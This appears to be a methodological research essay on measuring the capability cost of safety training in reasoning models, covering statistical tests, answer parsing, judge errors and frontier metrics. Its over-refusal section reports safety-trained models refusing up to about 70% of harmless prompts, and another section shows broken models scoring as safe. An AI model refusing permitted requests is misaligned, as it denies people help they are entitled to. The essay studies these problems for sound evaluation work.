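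A useful control for DirectRefusal would be to train s1.1-32B for the same number of steps on harmless questions, each with a one-line thought and an ordinary answer. If the control lost as much reasoning ability, the cause would be the short thoughts rather than the refusals. When developers mix safety data into pretraining, there is no "before" model, so the baseline has to be an otherwise identical model trained without those data.

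### Many settings, equal safety

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show how much depends on the choice of settings. They studied the reverse of the alignment tax, fine-tuning small chat models on harmless tasks and measuring the effect on safety. They compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, which projects some of the updates onto directions associated with alignment. Each method had four settings and five passes over the data, which gives 20 versions of each model to choose from. These are the percentages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics:

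| Version | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7 | 2.5 |

SafeLoRA reduced accuracy by 0.7 or 18.7 points, depending on the version. Someone who tested only the safest version would report a large tradeoff, even though most of the safety was available with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that safety losses in fine-tuning often came from poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps, not from an inherent tradeoff.

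After such a sweep, we can compare methods at the same level of safety. In the invented example from the first section, method A has no model with a safety score of 85. A laboratory could still average 85 by sending half its requests, chosen at random, to A's medium model (safety 80, ability 62) and the rest to its heavy one (safety 90, ability 50). Ability would then average 56. Method B's medium model scores 85 on safety and 68 on ability, which is 12 points higher.

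### Is SafeChain's loss larger than the noise?

A model that answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. If we treat the runs before and after safety training as independent samples, the difference in standard errors is

$$z=\frac{p_0-p_1}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n+p_1(1-p_1)/n}}.$$

When there is no real difference, $z$ falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. For s1.1-32B, Huang and colleagues' scores give:

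| Test | Questions | Fewer correct after SafeChain | $z$ | Fewer correct after DirectRefusal | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3 | 0.8 | 8 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 198 | 14 | 1.4 | 46 | 4.8 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 21 | 2.2 | 214 | 16.7 |

DirectRefusal's loss is much larger than noise would explain. With SafeChain, only the loss on MATH500 passes the usual significance threshold. The average loss of 7.09 points weights the three tests equally, so one AIME problem counts almost 17 times as much as one MATH500 problem, and $z$ for this average is only 1.6. If we weight all 728 questions equally, the loss is 5.2 points, $z$ is 2.7 and the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 9.1 points. We should be a little wary of this second weighting because it was chosen after seeing the results, but scores fell on all three tests. SafeChain probably made this model worse at reasoning, but the size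 of the loss is very uncertain from these tests.

Treating the runs as independent wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. A hard question is usually hard for both, and a paired test removes that shared variation. Let $b$ be the number of questions that the model got right before safety training and wrong afterwards, and $c$ the number that went the other way. Then

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

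From the published GPQA totals, we know only that $b-c=14$. With that difference, $z$ is 2.2 if $b=27$ and $c=13$, but 1.5 if $b=50$ and $c=36$. Researchers should therefore release results for each question.

The two counts are also each informative. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that remembering one new fact doesn't make up for forgetting another, so they report $b/n$ and $c/n$ separately. In their tests, instruction tuning made models forget some cultural and general knowledge while their mathematics improved, and an overall average would combine the loss and the gain.

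Some of these changes are only lucky guesses. On a test with $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-p_0}{k-1}\,(1-p_1).$$

The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to guess each option when it doesn't know the answer, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. For SafeChain's GPQA scores, about 13 questions (6.7%) should go from right to wrong by chance, and about 13 others from wrong to right.

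Repeated runs matter most on small tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ten times on AIME 2024 with different random seeds, it averaged 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Two runs of the same model would typically differ by about 9 points, nearly as much as SafeChain's apparent loss on that test. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can disagree.

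Sampling more answers to each question can't remove all the uncertainty, because the questions are also a sample. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, sampling $K$ answers per question multiplies the variance by $(1+2/K)/3$. Four answers halve the variance, but no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

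Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, one of the tests on which InstructGPT lost points, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, by Miller's count. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

None of this covers variation between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that safety scores changed with the random seed used in fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues report one trained model per dataset, so the values of $z$ above apply only to those models. A claim about SafeChain in general would need several training runs.

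A claim of no tax needs its own test, because a small experiment can easily miss a real loss. In an equivalence test, researchers fix a tolerance in advance, say 2 points, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this test and also checks that two samples from the same model show no difference. With accuracy near 90% and unpaired runs, a 90% interval would fit within 2 points only with about 1,200 questions or more, even if the measured difference were exactly zero. AIME, with 30 problems, is far too small for this test.

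Such checks are still unusual. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The calculations are easy, and *evalci* (2026) describes free software that runs paired and clustered comparisons on the output of standard test programs.

### Prompts, parsers and token limits

Statistical tests can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B with the same learning rate and number of passes. The losses on GPQA were similar, 23.2 points in the original experiment and 24.7 in the repetition. But on MATH500 the model lost 42.8 points in the original and only 18.2 in the repetition. That difference is far too large to be sampling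 noise, so something in the training or testing must have differed.

The prompt may explain some of the difference in any such comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that chat models lose accuracy without their usual conversation template, while some pretrained models may do better without one. Using the same prompt for both can therefore create or remove a measured tax, much as worked examples changed InstructGPT's losses. Harmon and colleagues gave pretrained models a few worked examples only to teach them the answer format. Software and hardware also affect scores. s1.1-7B scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one test program and 17.7% with another, and another small model's score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

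Then the program has to find the answer in the text. Harmon and colleagues describe how a model specialised in programming may answer a question about an American president and then continue with code, which makes the answer hard to extract. Xie and colleagues' results seem to include a more serious case. They give the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a MATH500 score of 19.2%, compared with 77.1% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. With the higher figure, the chat model's average over Xie and colleagues' four tests rises from 40.2% to 54.7%, and s1.1-7B's lead shrinks from 17.6 points to about 3.

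Refusals usually count as wrong answers. If a model leaves a share $r$ of the questions unanswered and gets a share $a$ of the rest right, its score is

$$\text{score}=(1-r)\,a.$$

DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's GPQA score from 58.6% to 35.4%. A model that refused 40% of the questions and was as accurate as before on the rest would get about the same score. Papers should therefore report the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions separately, though that accuracy can mislead if the model refuses mostly the hard questions.

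Token limits can also leave questions unanswered. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the thoughts and the final answer together, and s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model it was built from. s1.1-7B may have run out of tokens before answering. Reasoning training is unlikely to have destroyed half of its knowledge, since it scored well above the chat model on GPQA.

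This is an inference, because Xie and colleagues don't name truncation as the cause, and their other results suggest it isn't the full explanation. s1.1-7B scored 81.4% on MATH500 under the same 5,000-token limit, about the same as the 80.8% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured with 32,768 tokens. If 5,000 tokens are enough for competition mathematics, they should be enough for many multiple-choice questions. A failure to extract the answer letter seems at least as likely, and checking the saved outputs would show what happened.

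After safety training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro. Most questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Forgetting alone wouldn't push the score so far below that, so many of the answers must have been missing, unreadable or refusals.

### Why a damaged model can look safe

A model that can no longer write a coherent sentence can't explain how to build a bomb. If a test measures safety only by counting harmful answers, this model gets an excellent score. A plot of safety against ability then shows what looks like a tradeoff, even though the model may try to answer harmful requests as often as before.

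Vishnubhotla and colleagues found models with this kind of damage, although their automatic judge often made the opposite mistake. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions from several benchmarks. They judged the answers with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content.

Two of the tasks, ARC and BoolQ, teach a model to answer with a single letter or with "true" or "false". Some models then answered the harmful questions the same way. One replied "FALSE" to a user who wanted help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard classified the reply as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think "safe" is the better label for such replies because they contain nothing harmful.

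The harmful scores became almost meaningless as evidence of whether the model had become more likely to help criminals. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 27.0% harmful answers. The most accurate version trained on ARC scored 48.7%, and the most accurate version trained on BoolQ scored 5.2%, though neither task has anything to do with safety.

This also makes remedies hard to judge. SafeLoRA reduced the Qwen model's harmful score after training on ARC from 48.7% to 5.8%, while lowering accuracy by one point. But SafeLoRA also made answers more coherent after this kind of training, so much of the improvement may come from Llama Guard scoring readable sentences rather than from safer behavior.

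Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the training settings by performance on a task with checkable answers, then measuring safety on the resulting model. Otherwise, two methods may differ in safety only because one barely learned the task. They also recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text. High perplexity may mean the answers are incoherent.

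Tests of the alignment tax could easily include harmless questions in the same style as the harmful ones. If the model can't explain how to clean a carpet, we can learn little about its safety training from its failure to explain how to remove bloodstains.

Even when a model's answers are coherent, the choice of judge and questions can change the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge to measure whether the model complied with a request. As they trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model for longer on general instructions, its harmfulness score fell but its compliance rose. After mathematics training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another.

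R1-ACT may be another case of judge error. After R1-ACT training, s1.1-7B gave safe answers to 98.4% of the prompts in three tests judged mainly by Llama Guard. On a fourth test, a different judge rated 40.0% of its answers harmful. The fourth test uses different questions, but R1-ACT also trains the model to leave the final answer empty when a request is harmful, and a judge could easily misclassify an empty answer.

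Researchers can correct for a judge's errors if people label a sample of the answers. Suppose the judge flags a share $s$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. When the true rate of harmful answers is $h$, the measured rate is

$$h_{\text{measured}}=s\,h+f\,(1-h).$$

With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, a model that never gives a harmful answer still scores 5%, and true rates of 1% and 4% appear as 5.9% and 8.4%. Solving for $h$ recovers the true rate only if $s$ and $f$ are correct for the model being measured. Safety training can change the form of the answers, so the human sample should cover both the original and the trained model.

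### Over-refusal as a third axis

A plot of safety against exam scores leaves out the harmless requests that a model declines. Xie and colleagues tested this for s1.1-7B on XSTest's harmless prompts, none of which the original model refused. Here are their results next to the safety and reasoning scores, in per cent:

| Safety data | Examples | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Reasoning | Harmless prompts refused |
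|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.3 | 57.8 | 0.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5 | 18.5 | 50.2 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4 | 40.7 | 50.8 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | not reported | 69.8 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

The model trained on the full STAR-1 dataset clearly beats the R1-ACT model on safety and reasoning, but it refused far more harmless prompts, so neither is better on all three measures. R1-ACT includes 100 harmless requests with ordinary answers, which probably reduced its model's refusals. The two STAR-1 models are almost equally safe, but one refused 19 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than the other.

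Xie and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for models trained on the rephrased data, so we can't tell whether rephrasing reduces this problem too.

### Summarising a frontier in one number

Hypervolume condenses a method's frontier into one number. Each model defines a rectangle between its own scores and a fixed reference point that is worse than all of them, and the hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover. In the notation of *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026),

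$$\mathrm{HV}=\mathrm{Volume}\Big(\bigcup_i\,[\mathbf r_{\text{ref}},\mathbf r_i]\Big),$$

where $\mathbf r_i$ contains the scores of model $i$. Overlapping areas count once. *PARM* (2025) uses this measure to compare methods that balance helpfulness and harmlessness.

For the invented methods A and B, we can set the reference point at 40 for both safety and ability. A's heavy model (90, 50) covers an area of $50\times10=500$. Its medium model (80, 62) adds $40\times12=480$, and its light model (70, 68) adds $30\times6=180$, for a total of 1,160. The same calculation gives 1,503 for B, so B has the better frontier by this measure.

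The reference point can decide the result when neither side dominates. *APEX* (2026) notes that it affects how to interpret hypervolume. For example, with the reference at 40 on both axes, A's light model alone covers 840 and its heavy model alone covers 500. Raising the safety reference to 60 reverses the order, with the light model covering 280 and the heavy one 300.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* sets the reference slightly below the worst score of any method in the comparison. Adding one very poor method could then change the ranking of two good ones. It is therefore better to fix the reference in advance, for example at the lowest safety and ability anyone would accept in a deployed model.

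The area also depends on the scale of each axis. Raising safety from 98% to 99% halves the number of harmful answers, but it increases a model's area by less than 2% when the reference is at 40.

Adding over-refusal turns the area into a volume, and other axes are possible. *MoMHa* (2026) measures the volume over accuracy, safety and token efficiency for different setups of the software around a model. Only four of its 15 variants covered a meaningful volume that no other variant reached, and the variant optimised for accuracy alone wasn't among them. A single total doesn't show which region each variant covers, so papers should print the frontier next to it.

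### Skills that nobody tuned for

Choosing the best of many settings makes a method look better than it is. If 20 versions of a model are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of about 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose their most accurate versions using the same accuracy scores they report, so those scores are probably a little too high. Testing the chosen versions on new questions would remove this bias.

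Gains on a familiar test may also fail to carry over to a similar one. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested Oat-Zero-7B, a Qwen mathematics model trained further by reinforcement learning. It scored 28.0% on AIME 2024, up from 20.7% for the model it started from. On AIME 2025, it scored 8.8%, and the starting model scored 8.7%. If developers adjusted a remedy for the alignment tax until the AIME 2024 score recovered, that recovery might not carry over to similar tests either.

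New questions on the subjects in a remedy's training data are only a partial check, because many remedies protect the skills that their data cover. If a method replays mathematics problems during safety training, tests of translation or factual recall are more informative than new mathematics problems. Safety tests likewise need kinds of jailbreak that appear in neither the training data nor the tests used to choose the method's settings.
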